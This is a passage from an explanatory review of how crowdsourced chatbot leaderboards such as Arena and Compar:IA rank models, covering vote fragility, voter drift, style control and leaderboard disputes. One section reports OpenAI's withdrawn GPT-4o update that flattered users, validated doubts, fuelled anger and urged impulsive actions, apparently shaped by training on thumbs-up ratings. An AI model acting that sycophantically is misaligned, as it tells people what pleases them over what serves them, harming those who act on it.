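| Arena, web design | 18 of 10,501 votes | 0.17% |
| Arena, search | 61 of 24,469 votes | 0.25% |
| Professional tennis | 6 of 278 matches | 2.2% |
| MT-Bench | 92 of 3,355 votes | 2.7% |

In the text data, two versions of GPT-4 swapped places. When Huang and colleagues removed a random 1% of the votes, the leader changed in 23 of 100 trials. A random deletion of that size typically shifts the gap between two scores by about a tenth of its standard error. The lead must have been less than a tenth of a standard error for such small shifts to reverse the order so often. The usual significance test requires a lead of nearly two standard errors. The votes therefore gave no real reason to rank either version first, and ordinary error bars would have shown that too.

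The basketball result shows that a ranking can be fragile even when every result in it is correct, provided that the leaders are nearly level. A basketball game has a score, so nobody can misjudge the winner through haste or vanity, yet deleting 17 of almost 110,000 games changed the top team. Huang and colleagues found the same pattern in Arena's text data. Changing the top model took 2 deletions in the full data, 38 after they removed the second-placed model, and 63 after they removed the next four models.

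The percentages also exaggerate the contrast between Arena and MT-Bench, because most votes in a large arena have little to do with the leaders. If all 64 models in the text data had met equally often, only about 6% of the votes would have involved either of the top two, compared with 60% for MT-Bench's six models. This accounts for a factor of about ten in the almost 800-fold difference, and the sizes of the leads probably explain much of the rest. Huang and colleagues think MT-Bench is probably stable because of its expert judges and careful questions. These may have helped, but tennis rankings were almost as stable without either, and no one has compared the same models with and without them using equally large samples.

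The two deleted votes look like poor judgements. One person had asked how to make Python code that others could install, and preferred an unfinished answer from Vicuna-13b, a much weaker model than GPT-4. The other had asked for challenging C++ programming projects, and preferred a list of general ideas that mostly had little to do with C++. GPT-5.1, acting as a judge, thought a typical user would have chosen GPT-4's answer both times. Tamara Broderick, the study's senior author, told MIT that the voters may have clicked the wrong button, been inattentive or not known which answer was better. But the method is designed to pick out the most surprising votes, so we can't infer from these two how common poor judgements are among the other 57,475. GPT-5.1 also comes from the company that made GPT-4, so it may not be an impartial judge.

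This fragility remains when rankings account for confidence intervals. Huang and colleagues repeated the test on rankings in which models share a place unless their confidence intervals are clearly apart. Deleting 29 of the 57,477 text votes, about one in 2,000, brought another model into the group sharing first place. This is a milder change than a new sole leader.

More votes would not remove this sensitivity either, as Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020) explain in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, which introduced the method for studies in economics. Suppose A beats B by 510 votes to 490. Deleting 20 of A's wins, or 2% of the votes, produces a tie. If A leads by 510,000 to 490,000, the lead is far too large to be chance, but deleting 2% of the votes still produces a tie. Broderick and colleagues recommend more caution in applying such results to people who differ somewhat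 from those in the sample, rather than throwing the results out, because a lead that disappears without 2% of the votes could also disappear with a slightly different group of voters.

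## Who votes on public sites, what they ask, and how their standards change

Researchers know much more about what Arena's voters ask than about who they are. In a 2024 description of the site, Chiang and colleagues expected its users to be mainly "LLM hobbyists and researchers who are eager to experiment" with the latest models, and warned that this could bias the results. This was a prediction, but their records fit it. The site received one or two thousand votes on an ordinary day, with spikes when it added new models or updated the leaderboard, events that most people who use a chatbot for tasks like rewriting an email don't follow.

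### Voters known only by a network address

A public log of Arena's votes up to August 2024 identifies each voter by a scrambled version of their network address. It also gives the time, the language of the prompt and the length of each answer, but not the voter's age, country or occupation. The address is only a rough guide to identity, because colleagues in one office may share an address and one person may vote from both a laptop and a phone. The 2025 votes that Moondra and colleagues analysed do not include these scrambled addresses.

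In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Zihan Chen, Lei Nico Zheng and Di Zhu count 491,867 addresses behind the log's 1.8 million votes, an average of fewer than four votes per address. But among the votes they studied most closely, the busiest 1% of addresses cast 22%, and the 6% of addresses that stayed active for at least a month cast 29%. The Bradley–Terry model counts votes rather than voters, so a small group of regulars has a large influence on the scores.

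The leaderboard's mix of voters also changed noticeably within a year, judging by the languages they used. In Chiang and colleagues' data, which end in January 2024, 77% of conversations were in English and less than 2% in Russian. In the votes that Chen, Zheng and Zhu studied, 92% of which date from 2024, English accounted for 57% and Russian for 9%. The second set leaves out some models and has no language label for about 6% of prompts, but even if all the unlabelled prompts were in English, the English share would be only 62%.

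A few voters don't evaluate the models. Chiang and colleagues identified 25 whose prompts were repetitive or meaningless, such as "hi" sent a hundred times. They tested a filter that compares the votes from each IP address with earlier votes on the same pairs of models. At one setting, it caught 13 of the 25 and wrongly flagged one of 25 ordinary users. The 12 it missed behaved normally some of the time.

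### What voters ask

In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Minji Jung and colleagues at Yonsei University sorted 135,634 Arena votes from April to July 2025 by topic and found that about 30% of the prompts concerned software development or AI. A language model wrote a short description of each prompt, and software grouped the descriptions into 400 clusters. With a language model's help, the researchers arranged the clusters into 53 broader categories.

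Chiang and colleagues had reached a more reassuring conclusion from earlier prompts. They found 600 clusters, the largest of which held only about 1% of the prompts, and took this as a sign of diversity. The two findings are compatible, because a set of prompts can cover every subject and still contain far too many about one of them. Basic Python, database queries and C++ programming each made up only 0.2% or 0.3% of the earlier prompts, but dozens of such clusters can add up to a large share.

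Whether 30% is too many depends on the target population. Jung and colleagues conclude that developers are overrepresented. This is plausible, but they give no comparable figure for chatbot users in general. A company choosing a model for its programmers might want a larger share.

The mix of topics matters because a model's lead can depend on it. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with Llama-2-70b-chat, a weaker model, on 30 prompts from each of several topics. GPT-4 won 97% of the comparisons on programming games in Python, but only 53% on film recommendations. (The judge was a newer version of GPT-4, which may have favoured its relative, but this would not easily explain such a large difference between topics.)

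Voters can learn almost nothing about a model from some prompts. Jung and colleagues found more than 1,000 that were only greetings, such as "hi there". Voters picked a winner in 79% of these cases, compared with about 73% across all votes. It is odd that they were more decisive about greetings than about prompts in general, although someone could sincerely prefer the friendlier of two greetings. Another 205 prompts asked how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry", a well-known trick question for language models. The two groups together make up only about 1% of the votes, so they are better evidence of how some people use the site than of serious damage to the ranking.

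### Rankings by topic and language

Jung and colleagues also ranked the models within each of the 53 categories and calculated the rank correlation between each ranking and the overall one. This correlation equals 1 when two orders are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was above 0.93 for applied engineering, home maintenance, and servers and storage, but it was 0.76 for simple factual questions, 0.70 for the visible parts of websites and 0.60 for data processing.

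None of the eight Claude models reached the overall top 20, yet three were in the top five for data processing. MiniMax-M1 came 19th overall but first in mathematics, where it won 138 votes and lost 30. Chance cannot plausibly explain that record, but it may explain part of the lower correlations, because small categories produce erratic rankings. The researchers smoothed the win rates to limit this, but they did not adjust for the strength of opponents, so a model that faced weak opponents in one category would look better there than it should.

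Servers and websites are both software work, but only one of the two categories ranked models in nearly the overall order. Giving less weight to all coding prompts would be a crude correction because its effect would depend on which kinds of coding question dominated. Jung and colleagues instead built a tool that lets readers choose and weight the categories they care about. One of the ten practitioners who tried it dismissed a model's 100% win rate in a mathematics category because it was based on so few votes. Anyone who narrows a ranking to their own needs will likewise have fewer votes to rely on.

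Moondra and colleagues grouped votes from the same 2025 release by language, type of task and hour. They measured the gap between the best and worst models in each group's ranking, and took a wide gap as a sign that the group's voters agreed. Grouping by language produced much wider gaps than grouping by task or hour, which produced gaps similar to those from random groups. They conclude that language is the main source of disagreement.

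Moondra and colleagues' very small groups probably exaggerate this effect, because if a model has won its only two votes, the Bradley–Terry model will push its score up without limit. They also tested each ranking on the same votes they had used to fit it, which makes rankings based on few votes look more accurate than they are. Their comparison of the 15 languages with the most votes is more convincing, and it shows some models near the top in one language and far down in another.

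Differences in how the two groups divided the prompts may explain why Moondra and colleagues' finding that task matters little seems to contradict Jung and colleagues. Moondra and colleagues used Arena's ten labels, such as creativity and technical accuracy. One prompt can have several labels, so the resulting rankings share many votes and can't differ much. Jung and colleagues' 53 categories don't overlap, so their rankings can differ more, both because of real differences between tasks and by chance.

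Moondra and colleagues also understate how far apart the models are. They convert a 400-point gap into a 73% win rate, but on the scale leaderboards use, it corresponds to 91%. In May 2026, 50 points separated first from fiftieth place on Arena, which gives the leader a 57% win rate against the fiftieth-place model, not the 53% they report.

### Harsher verdicts on unchanged models

Moondra and colleagues list time among the sources of disagreement, but grouping votes by the hour cannot show how voters change over months. Chen, Zheng and Zhu studied these longer-term changes. People often complain that a chatbot has got worse, but either the chatbot or the people judging it may have changed. To separate the two, the researchers used only votes between models that stayed the same, which were either dated versions that companies publish as fixed, such as gpt-4-0613, or open-weight models, whose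 files anyone can download. This left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs of models, cast between May 2023 and August 2024.

They focused on the "both are bad" button. In their account, a voter presses it when even the better answer falls short of a minimum standard. If q_A and q_B are the qualities the voter perceives and r is the standard, the voter rejects both answers when

max(q_A, q_B) < r

If the models are fixed, these votes can become more common in three ways. Voters may raise their standard, they may notice more faults in the same answers, or something else, such as harder prompts, may make the answers worse.

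The researchers estimated a single monthly change in the share of "both are bad" votes across all pairs of models, giving each pair its own baseline. The share averaged 17.1% and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.4 to 2.1. In 2024 alone, it rose by 1.91 points a month.

The direction of this trend is better established than its speed. Few pairs stayed on the site for long, so the estimate combines many short, overlapping records. When the researchers estimated each month separately, the total rise from May 2023 to August 2024 was 17.8 points, or about 1.2 a month. Only fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in both periods, May to October 2023 and February to August 2024. The share of rejections rose in all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% on average.

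Voters became harder to please without changing which model they preferred. The extra rejections replaced votes for a winner, while the share of ties stayed about the same. When voters did choose a winner in 2024, they picked the stronger model about two-thirds of the time, with a trend of 0.00 points a month. Over the log's seven months of 2024, the data are consistent with a change in that share of no more than 1.9 points in either direction, while rejections rose by about 14 points.

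The preference for stronger models was less steady in 2023, falling by as much as 9.4 points in the early months, when there were few votes and models. Pairs that moved in opposite directions could cancel out in the 2024 average, so we cannot conclude from it that every model kept its place.

Rising rejections can still affect a leaderboard's scores. Chen, Zheng and Zhu's own ratings count "both are bad" as half a win for each model. Suppose the stronger model wins two-thirds of the decisive votes, and the share of decisive votes falls from 64% to 50%. Its lead shrinks from about 75 points to 58, even though it still wins two-thirds of the decisive votes.

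### Did the voters change, or something else?

Chen, Zheng and Zhu repeated the analysis in 28 ways to test other explanations. The table shows some of these results, along with separate tests that follow individual addresses.

| Votes compared | Monthly rise in "both are bad", in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All votes between unchanged models | 1.71 |
| Adjusted for the prompt's language, difficulty and length | 1.57 |
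| Easy English prompts with a single exchange | 1.30 |
| Models whose answers stayed about the same length | 1.16 |
| Votes between one change to the voting page and the next | 1.03 |
| Same address, active for at least a month | 1.90 |
| Same address judging the same two models again | 2.30 |
| Each address's first vote, by month of arrival | 1.25 |

Harder prompts are the most serious rival explanation. The log records difficulty labels but not the prompts, so the adjustment could miss a gradual move towards more demanding questions. But the rise also appears among easy prompts, and unrecorded differences between prompts would have to matter far more than the recorded ones to explain all of it. Companies could also have caused the rise by changing how they ran their models, for example by adding a hidden instruction that changed the answers but not the model. Such changes often affect answer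 length, and models with stable answer lengths show a smaller but still clear rise.

Testing for changes within the same address is important because a public site constantly gains and loses voters. The 24,508 addresses active for at least a month became harsher over time, which would not have happened if sceptics had simply replaced early enthusiasts. The strictest test compares verdicts from the same address on the same pair at least a month apart. Its estimate of 2.30 is imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 1.0 to 3.6, because it depends on only 1,292 addresses.

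Later newcomers were also harsher, even on their first recorded vote, so experience on Arena cannot fully explain the change. They may have used better chatbots elsewhere before arriving. They may also have been different kinds of people from earlier newcomers, but this cannot be checked from the log.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu think people's standards rise as the technology improves. A typical model on the site in August 2024 has an expected score of 78% against a typical one from May 2023, counting a tie as half a win. Yet voters rejected both answers slightly more often at the end of the period (20.6%) than at the start (19.4%). This fits their theory but does not prove it, because the models improved so steadily that we cannot separate the effect of that improvement from the effect of anything else that grew over the same months.

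Because Arena chooses which models each visitor sees, the researchers could more directly test one version of the theory, that a single strong answer is enough to raise a voter's standard. If it were, voters should give a harsher verdict right after a battle with a strong model, but they did not. Any change in standards must therefore build up slowly.

The votes also can't show whether people demanded more or read more carefully. The difference matters to an evaluator, because the harsher verdicts would suggest deeper assessment if voters had learned to spot errors they used to miss.

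### Using unchanged models as a reference

Of the 18 unchanged models with enough votes to test, 17 showed a clear rise in rejections, averaging 1.40 points a month across the group. A company that tracked only its own model would have mistaken this change in voters for a decline in the model.

For each of the 18 models, Chen, Zheng and Zhu estimated the monthly change from pairs that did not include that model, then subtracted it from the model's own results. This correction reduced the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19, but three models still had a significant rise and one had a significant fall.

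For example, if a chatbot's rejection rate rose from 18% to 25% over several months while the rate for the reference pairs rose by 6 points, only 1 point of the increase would be specific to the chatbot. This comparison works only if voters keep judging the reference models, and it doesn't control for changes in the prompts. A stricter check would be to show new voters the same saved prompts and answers each month.

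A developer who wants to know whether customers are satisfied today needs the figure without the drift correction, because customers' standards really have risen. Chen, Zheng and Zhu recommend publishing both the corrected and uncorrected figures. The correction doesn't address self-selection, since the same kinds of people judge the reference models.

### Which models voters see

The operators of a voting site decide which models appear, how often, and which scores they publish. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Arena's decisions favoured a few large companies. Several of them work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose this.

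Singh and colleagues' main complaint was that companies could test several unreleased versions of a model and publish only the best score. They counted 27 versions from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release. Every score contains some luck, so the highest of several scores will be too high on average, even if the versions are identical. To demonstrate this, they submitted the same model twice under different names. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Arena replied, correctly, that the confidence intervals overlapped and the difference was noise, but a company that publishes only the higher score still benefits from that noise.

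The size of this benefit is still in dispute. Singh and colleagues' simulation gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one part of the paper and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena objected that these figures depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions vary. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks as new votes arrive.

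A rough calculation supports Arena's figure for versions of equal quality. With 3,000 votes between closely matched models, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, and the highest of 50 such scores will be about 2.25 standard errors too high, or 14 points. A much larger gain requires versions that differ, and then the company has found one that Arena's voters like better. Whether that is useful product testing or a misleading advantage depends on how closely those voters resemble the company's customers. Even 11 points is more than the 7-point gap between the top two models on the current text ranking.

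Singh and colleagues also found that some models appeared much more often than others. On its busiest day, a Google or OpenAI model took part in up to 34% of votes, compared with 3.3% for any model from Reka, a small company. Arena said it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. Extra appearances make a score more precise without raising it, but they give the developer more examples of what voters ask.

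Those examples may be valuable. When Singh and colleagues trained a model partly on Arena data, its win rate on an automated test built from Arena prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena pointed out that another language model judges this test, so the result does not show how much the win rate would have risen with human voters.

One of the disputes is mostly about which models count as open. Arena objected to a figure of 8.8% for open models' share of the leaderboard data and put it at 40.9%. The 8.8% covers only fully open-source models. Singh and colleagues report another 29.7% for open-weight models, which brings their total to about 39%.

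In its reply, Arena promised that if more than 10 models had been tested in parallel before a release, it would mark the released model's score as "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 fresh votes. Arena also promised to show which models it had retired. Singh and colleagues had found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing, although Arena officially listed only 47 as retired.

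### People missing from the logs

Arena's founders estimated that more than a million people had visited the site by March 2024, but only about 90,000 had voted by that January. Some of the others came to chat with a model they chose, which does not produce a ranked vote. The voting log has no data on visitors who left without voting or on the much larger number of chatbot users who never visited the site.

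This makes some results impossible to interpret. Jung and colleagues looked at 81 decisive votes on disputed political and historical questions where at least one answer took a side. Answers that took a side won 54% of the time (95% interval 44% to 65%). Voters may not have felt strongly about whether an answer took a side, or two opposing camps may have cancelled each other out. We can't tell which from the log, but if the camps cancelled out, the result would change whenever one became more active on the site.

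## What wins a vote on public sites

Longer answers win more votes on Arena, and so do answers with headings, bold text and bullet points. Appearance may sway voters, or better models may write fuller and clearer answers. A site's operators can estimate how strongly each feature correlates with winning and adjust the scores for it, a correction called style control. But they can't tell from the votes alone whether they are removing a bias or a real difference in quality.

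### How style control works

The ordinary Bradley–Terry model predicts a vote only from which two models answered. Style control adds a term for each feature of presentation. With length as the only added feature, the formula becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a − γz))

Here a and b are the models' scores as before, z is how much longer A's answer is than B's, and γ measures how strongly extra length goes with winning. If γ is zero, this is the ordinary formula. With several features, each has its own γ and z, and the formula adds up the products γz.

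Chatbot Arena's operators, LMSYS, introduced the method in *Does style matter?* (August 2024). They measure length in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and divide the difference between two answers' lengths by their combined length. A difference of 20 tokens is therefore 2% for answers of 520 and 500 tokens (20/1,020), but 33% for answers of 40 and 20 tokens (20/60). They then rescale these figures so that a z of 1 is one standard deviation, a typical difference between two answers.

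The coefficient for length was 0.249. If models A and B are equally good and A's answer is one standard deviation longer, A's odds of winning rise by a factor of 1.28 (e^0.249). Its expected share of the votes is then 56% instead of 50%, which is equivalent to 43 points on the leaderboard scale.

Suppose model A wins 60% of its votes against model B, which puts it 70 points ahead, and its answers are typically one standard deviation longer. Style control attributes 43 of those points to length, leaving A 27 points ahead. It therefore predicts that A would win 54% of the votes if the two models' answers were equally long.

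The software can separate preference for a model from preference for length only because the difference in length varies from vote to vote. If model A's answers were always longer than model B's by the same amount, nobody could tell from the votes between them whether people liked A or liked longer answers. In practice, A sometimes writes the shorter answer, and the coefficient reflects how much worse models do when their answer is the shorter one.

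Style control takes no account of why an answer is long. Suppose someone asks why their car won't start. One long answer explains how to tell a flat battery from a faulty starter motor or an empty tank. Another, equally long, mentions only the battery, but praises the question first and repeats itself at the end. Style control takes the same number of points from both, so it penalises thoroughness as much as padding. LMSYS acknowledges this problem. On a reasoning question, for example, working through the steps makes an answer both longer and better.

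### Arena's corrections since 2024

The first version of style control counted length, headings, bold text and lists. Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, because longer answers tend to contain more lists.

The correction changed some ranks a great deal. (Models could share a rank.)

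| Model | Raw rank | Correcting for length | Correcting for formatting | Correcting for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Length had the largest coefficient, but correcting for formatting alone moved Claude 3 Opus much further than correcting for length alone. The effect of a correction depends on both the coefficient and how much the model's style differs from its opponents'. If a model's answers are about as long as its opponents', correcting for length barely changes its score, however much voters reward length.

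Arena still extends its Bradley–Terry model in this way. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) used Arena leaderboard data from July 2026 that included both raw and style-controlled rankings.

Arena began turning 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons between two randomly chosen models. In the resulting votes, the model on the left had an advantage, and so did any model from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. In May 2026 Arena added two more terms to its statistical model to correct for these advantages, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. Few people would object to correcting for an answer's position, since it has nothing to do with quality. Correcting for length and formatting is more contentious because they are part of the answer.

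### Votes on the French government's arena

The most detailed evidence on how presentation affects votes comes from Compar:IA, a voting site that the French Ministry of Culture and the government's digital directorate opened to the public in October 2024. Zilinskas, who works for Compar:IA, wrote the study with two co-authors at Université Paris Dauphine-PSL. He has an interest in the site's reputation, but the study casts doubt on a correction that the site applies by default.

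Zilinskas and colleagues analysed 137,293 decisive votes on French-language conversations, of which 15,552 (11%) followed more than one turn. Some people kept chatting after voting, so the researchers measured only the text on screen at the time of the vote. They first fitted a model with five formatting features, then added length and seven measures of language, such as readability and vocabulary variety.

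The table shows how much a model's odds of winning rise when its answer has one standard deviation more of a given feature than its opponent's.

| Feature | On its own | With the other formatting features | With length and language added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 27.0% | 19.0% | 11.0% |
| Headings | 22.3% | 9.1% | 6.8% |
| Lists | 16.8% | 6.6% | 1.7% (not significant) |
| Emoji | 8.8% | 3.5% | 3.3% |
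| Code blocks | 4.8% | 0.8% (not significant) | 2.4% |

For two evenly matched models, 19.0% higher odds would raise the share of votes from 50% to 54%, a gain of about 30 points on the leaderboard scale. In the full model, the 11.0% for bold text is worth about 18 points. (The full model covers only the 127,092 votes with every measurement available. On those same votes, the figure for bold text with formatting alone was 20.4%, so the missing votes do not explain the drop.)

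Most of the figures shrink as features are added to the model because the features tend to appear together. An answer with many headings is usually longer and has plenty of bold text, so the model divides the credit among these features. The percentages therefore don't show what would happen if someone bolded a few words in a finished answer.

Compar:IA's coefficients are not comparable with Arena's, because they are based on absolute differences between answers rather than relative ones. Bold text mattered more than length on Compar:IA and less than length on Arena, but this does not mean that French voters are unusually fond of bold text.

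Variety of vocabulary had a larger figure than any formatting feature, at 16.8%. The researchers measured it as the proportion of different words in each stretch of 50 words, which makes it nearly independent of the answer's length. Voters may prefer varied language, but technical terms and specific detail could also raise this proportion.

Length itself raised the odds of winning by 8.3% in the full model, but the effect depended on how long the answers already were. One standard deviation of extra length went with 44.6% higher odds when answers were short, but only 6.3% higher odds when they were already long. This fits the idea that voters want complete answers, since short ones are more likely to leave something out. It also fits a superficial preference for answers that look longer, because a hundred extra tokens are far more noticeable in a short answer.

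The effect of some formatting depended on the task. Code blocks, which set code apart from the surrounding text, raised the odds of winning a vote by 13.1% on coding requests and lowered them by 6.1% on writing requests. Voters seem to have rewarded code blocks where they were useful, and a single correction for all tasks would not account for this. The evidence is rough because the researchers sorted prompts by keyword, a method they had not validated, and could not classify about a third of the prompts.

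Bold text also mattered much less in longer conversations. In the statistical model with only formatting features, it raised the odds of winning by 30.1% after a single turn and by 7.4% after several. In the full model the figures were 15.8% and 3.1%, while the figure for vocabulary fell only from 16.2% to 13.7%. Perhaps formatting matters more when voters have little else to judge by. But people choose whether to continue a conversation, and those who do may have different questions or may already be more careful. The number of turns is also a crude measure of how deeply voters assess responses, so this is at most suggestive evidence that deeper assessment makes them less sensitive to formatting.

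### What the correction does to a ranking

Correcting for formatting moved Mistral Large from 3rd place to 24th among the 116 models in the study. The full adjustment moved 36 models by ten ranks or more, including gpt-oss-120b, which fell 48 places, and GPT-5.3, which rose 43. On Compar:IA's own leaderboard on 27 July 2026, style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th in the raw ranking to first, and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th.

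These moves are large given how little the added features help predict individual votes. A statistical model with formatting features correctly classified 63.5% of the votes, and adding length and language raised this only to 64.2%, even though the researchers tested it on the votes they had used to fit it. A small advantage in each vote can move a language model many places in the ranking if its rivals have similar scores.

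If formatting simply misleads voters, a ranking that corrects for it ought to agree better with tests that have known answers. Zilinskas and colleagues compared their rankings with seven such benchmarks and found no improvement:

| Benchmark | Models compared | Raw ranking | Corrected for formatting | Full adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index (broad ability) | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
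| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 |

The figures are rank correlations with each benchmark. The formatting correction slightly lowered the correlation with all seven benchmarks, but this is weak evidence that the correction makes rankings worse. The benchmarks share many models, so they are not independent tests, and each confidence interval for the change includes zero. The Epoch comparison also leaves out GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium, which moved furthest on the live leaderboard.

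The formatting correction slightly raised the French ranking's correlation with Arena's style-controlled ranking, from 0.768 to 0.808, although chance could explain this change too. Agreement between the two groups of voters also doesn't show that either group is right.

### Is style a bias or a sign of quality?

In the votes on Compar:IA, models with higher raw scores tend to use more formatting, with a correlation of 0.60. This could be because formatting wins them votes they don't deserve, or because the companies that build the best models also train them to organise their answers well. Zilinskas and colleagues conclude that they can't tell from their data how much each explanation contributes.

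Voters may also have good reason to prefer formatted answers, even when the formatting adds no information. Someone cooking from a phone will find numbered steps easier to follow than a paragraph containing the same instructions. That preference is reasonable, but it does not show that the model knows more about cooking. Removing its effect from the scores would make the ranking reflect what people want less well, and the ranking would still be no better at measuring accuracy.

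The right ranking therefore depends on how the buyer will use the model. A company building a chat app has reason to look at the raw ranking, because its customers will see the formatting, but a company running a telephone service would do better with the corrected one. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings and saying plainly that a correction for length may also remove some credit for completeness.

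A site could measure the effect of formatting alone by randomly showing some voters an answer with bold text and headings, showing others the same words without them, and comparing the results. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run trials of this kind. The experiments in the next section vary tone or correctness instead of formatting. The preference for long answers may not hold for all voters, since longer answers did not win in one recruited panel.

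### A chat version that nobody could download

Developers can train a model to produce a style that voters like, whether or not voters have good reasons for liking it. On 5 April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, which anyone could download. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) praised Maverick's performance relative to its cost and cited an LMArena score of 1,417. But that score belonged to an "experimental chat version", not to the downloadable model.

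Within days, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the version on the site was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", in a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog. LMArena added the downloadable version to the leaderboard, changed its policies and published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's comparisons. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that, in these comparisons, the experimental version consistently wrote longer, more formatted answers with frequent emoticons. The downloadable version ranked 32nd, according to a social media post of 11 April quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

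According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, LMArena's rules did not specifically forbid customised versions. Meta had also labelled its version as experimental. But using that version's score of 1,417 to promote Maverick was misleading, because developers who downloaded Maverick would have received a different model.

The case shows that a company can tune a model to do much better with Arena's voters, but not how much of the improvement came from style. The two versions may have differed in more than style, and the comparisons don't show how either would have done with the same content in a different tone.

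Arena later extended style control to emoji and tone, using Gemini 2.0 Flash to sort answers into five tones from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. With emoji and tone controlled for, the experimental Maverick and xAI's Grok 3 fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.7, which had a more neutral style, rose.

If better models also tend to be more cheerful, those win rates partly reflect skill. But a positive tone was still associated with winning after Arena's ranking model controlled for which model wrote each answer. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones 54% of the time, which Arena attributes to people asking chatbots to insult them for fun.

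### An update that users liked

Later the same month, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, because the new version was too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI released it on 24 and 25 April and began to withdraw it on 28 April.

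Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran an A/B test in which a small number of ChatGPT users tried it. The company judges such tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences in side-by-side comparisons, and how much people use the model. The users seemed to like the update. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. OpenAI released the update because of the users' favourable response, and later called that decision wrong.

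OpenAI trains its models by rewarding answers that score well on several measures, and for this update it also added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together reduced the influence of the main measure that had kept sycophancy in check, and that the ratings probably made the model more sycophantic. If users tend to approve of agreeable answers, training on their ratings will make a model more agreeable, and this will look like an improvement on a test that relies on similar ratings.

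Better sampling might not have caught the problem, because the people in the test were already ChatGPT users rather than visitors to a voting site, although OpenAI does not say how it chose them. Asking them to read more carefully might not have helped much either. Someone angry with their sister may sincerely prefer the answer that takes their side, and regret it only after sending the message it encouraged. OpenAI said in its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

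OpenAI published no figures from the test, and its explanation of the cause was an early assessment. The update combined several changes, including one to how ChatGPT used its memory of earlier conversations, so the user ratings may not have been the main cause. The account is stronger evidence that favourable user feedback can miss a serious fault than that the feedback caused it. Because OpenAI was admitting its own mistake, it had little reason to invent the favourable test results.

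### Rereading the votes

Surge AI tried to measure how often voters choose the worse answer, which neither style control nor the two cases show. It reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. Surge sells human-labelled data and evaluations to AI developers, so it gains if those developers lose confidence in Arena's unpaid voters.

Surge treats the 52% as the share of votes that were wrong, but its article gives too little information to support this. It leaves out how Surge chose the 500 votes, who reread them, what standard the readers applied, whether they knew which answer had won, and how they counted ties.

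Surge's reviewers disagreed with 52% of the votes. If every vote had picked a winner, they would have disagreed with about half by tossing a coin, so taken literally, the figure means that the votes matched their judgement no better than chance. That is hard to reconcile with how clearly votes separate strong models from weak ones. In the Arena data that Lee analysed, the better model in a typical pair won about 82% of the decisive votes.

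Surge may have picked mostly close or doubtful votes. Its reviewers may also have called many pairs a tie when the voter had chosen a winner, which would count as disagreement even if the voter's choice was reasonable. Some disagreement would reflect taste even in a good sample, since the four motivated students in Zhao and colleagues' study often disagreed with one another.

Surge's two examples are more convincing than its percentage, because anyone can check them. In one, the winning answer claimed that a round 9-inch cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular pan. The round pan has an area of about 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117, so a cook who swapped the rectangular pan for the round one would have far too much batter. In the other, the winning answer placed a line from *The Wizard of Oz* in the wrong scene. Voters could have caught either mistake in a minute.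 Surge blames voters who skim for two seconds, but it gives no data on how long they spent, and two chosen examples can't show how common such mistakes are.

To estimate that, a researcher would need to draw votes at random and hide the winner from the reviewers. It would be best to start with questions that have checkable answers, because disagreements about those can't be put down to taste. Having at least two people review each vote would show how often reviewers disagree with each other, and so how much they could be expected to disagree with the original voters even if those voters had been careful.

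## Experiments on how closely people check answers

A voting log records which answer someone chose, but rarely whether it was right. Researchers can uncover mistakes in the chosen answers by rereading old votes, as Surge AI did, but they can't tell from this whether the voter missed the mistake, noticed it and liked the answer anyway, or had no way of checking. To find out, they need answers whose faults they already know, and some control over who judges them and for how long.

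### What an overall score leaves out

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of paid workers to look for errors in 900 answers and another group to rate the same answers from 1 to 5 by whatever standard they liked. The prompts asked for summaries of news articles, product descriptions and how-to advice. Four language models wrote most of the answers, and the researchers added some human-written ones for comparison.

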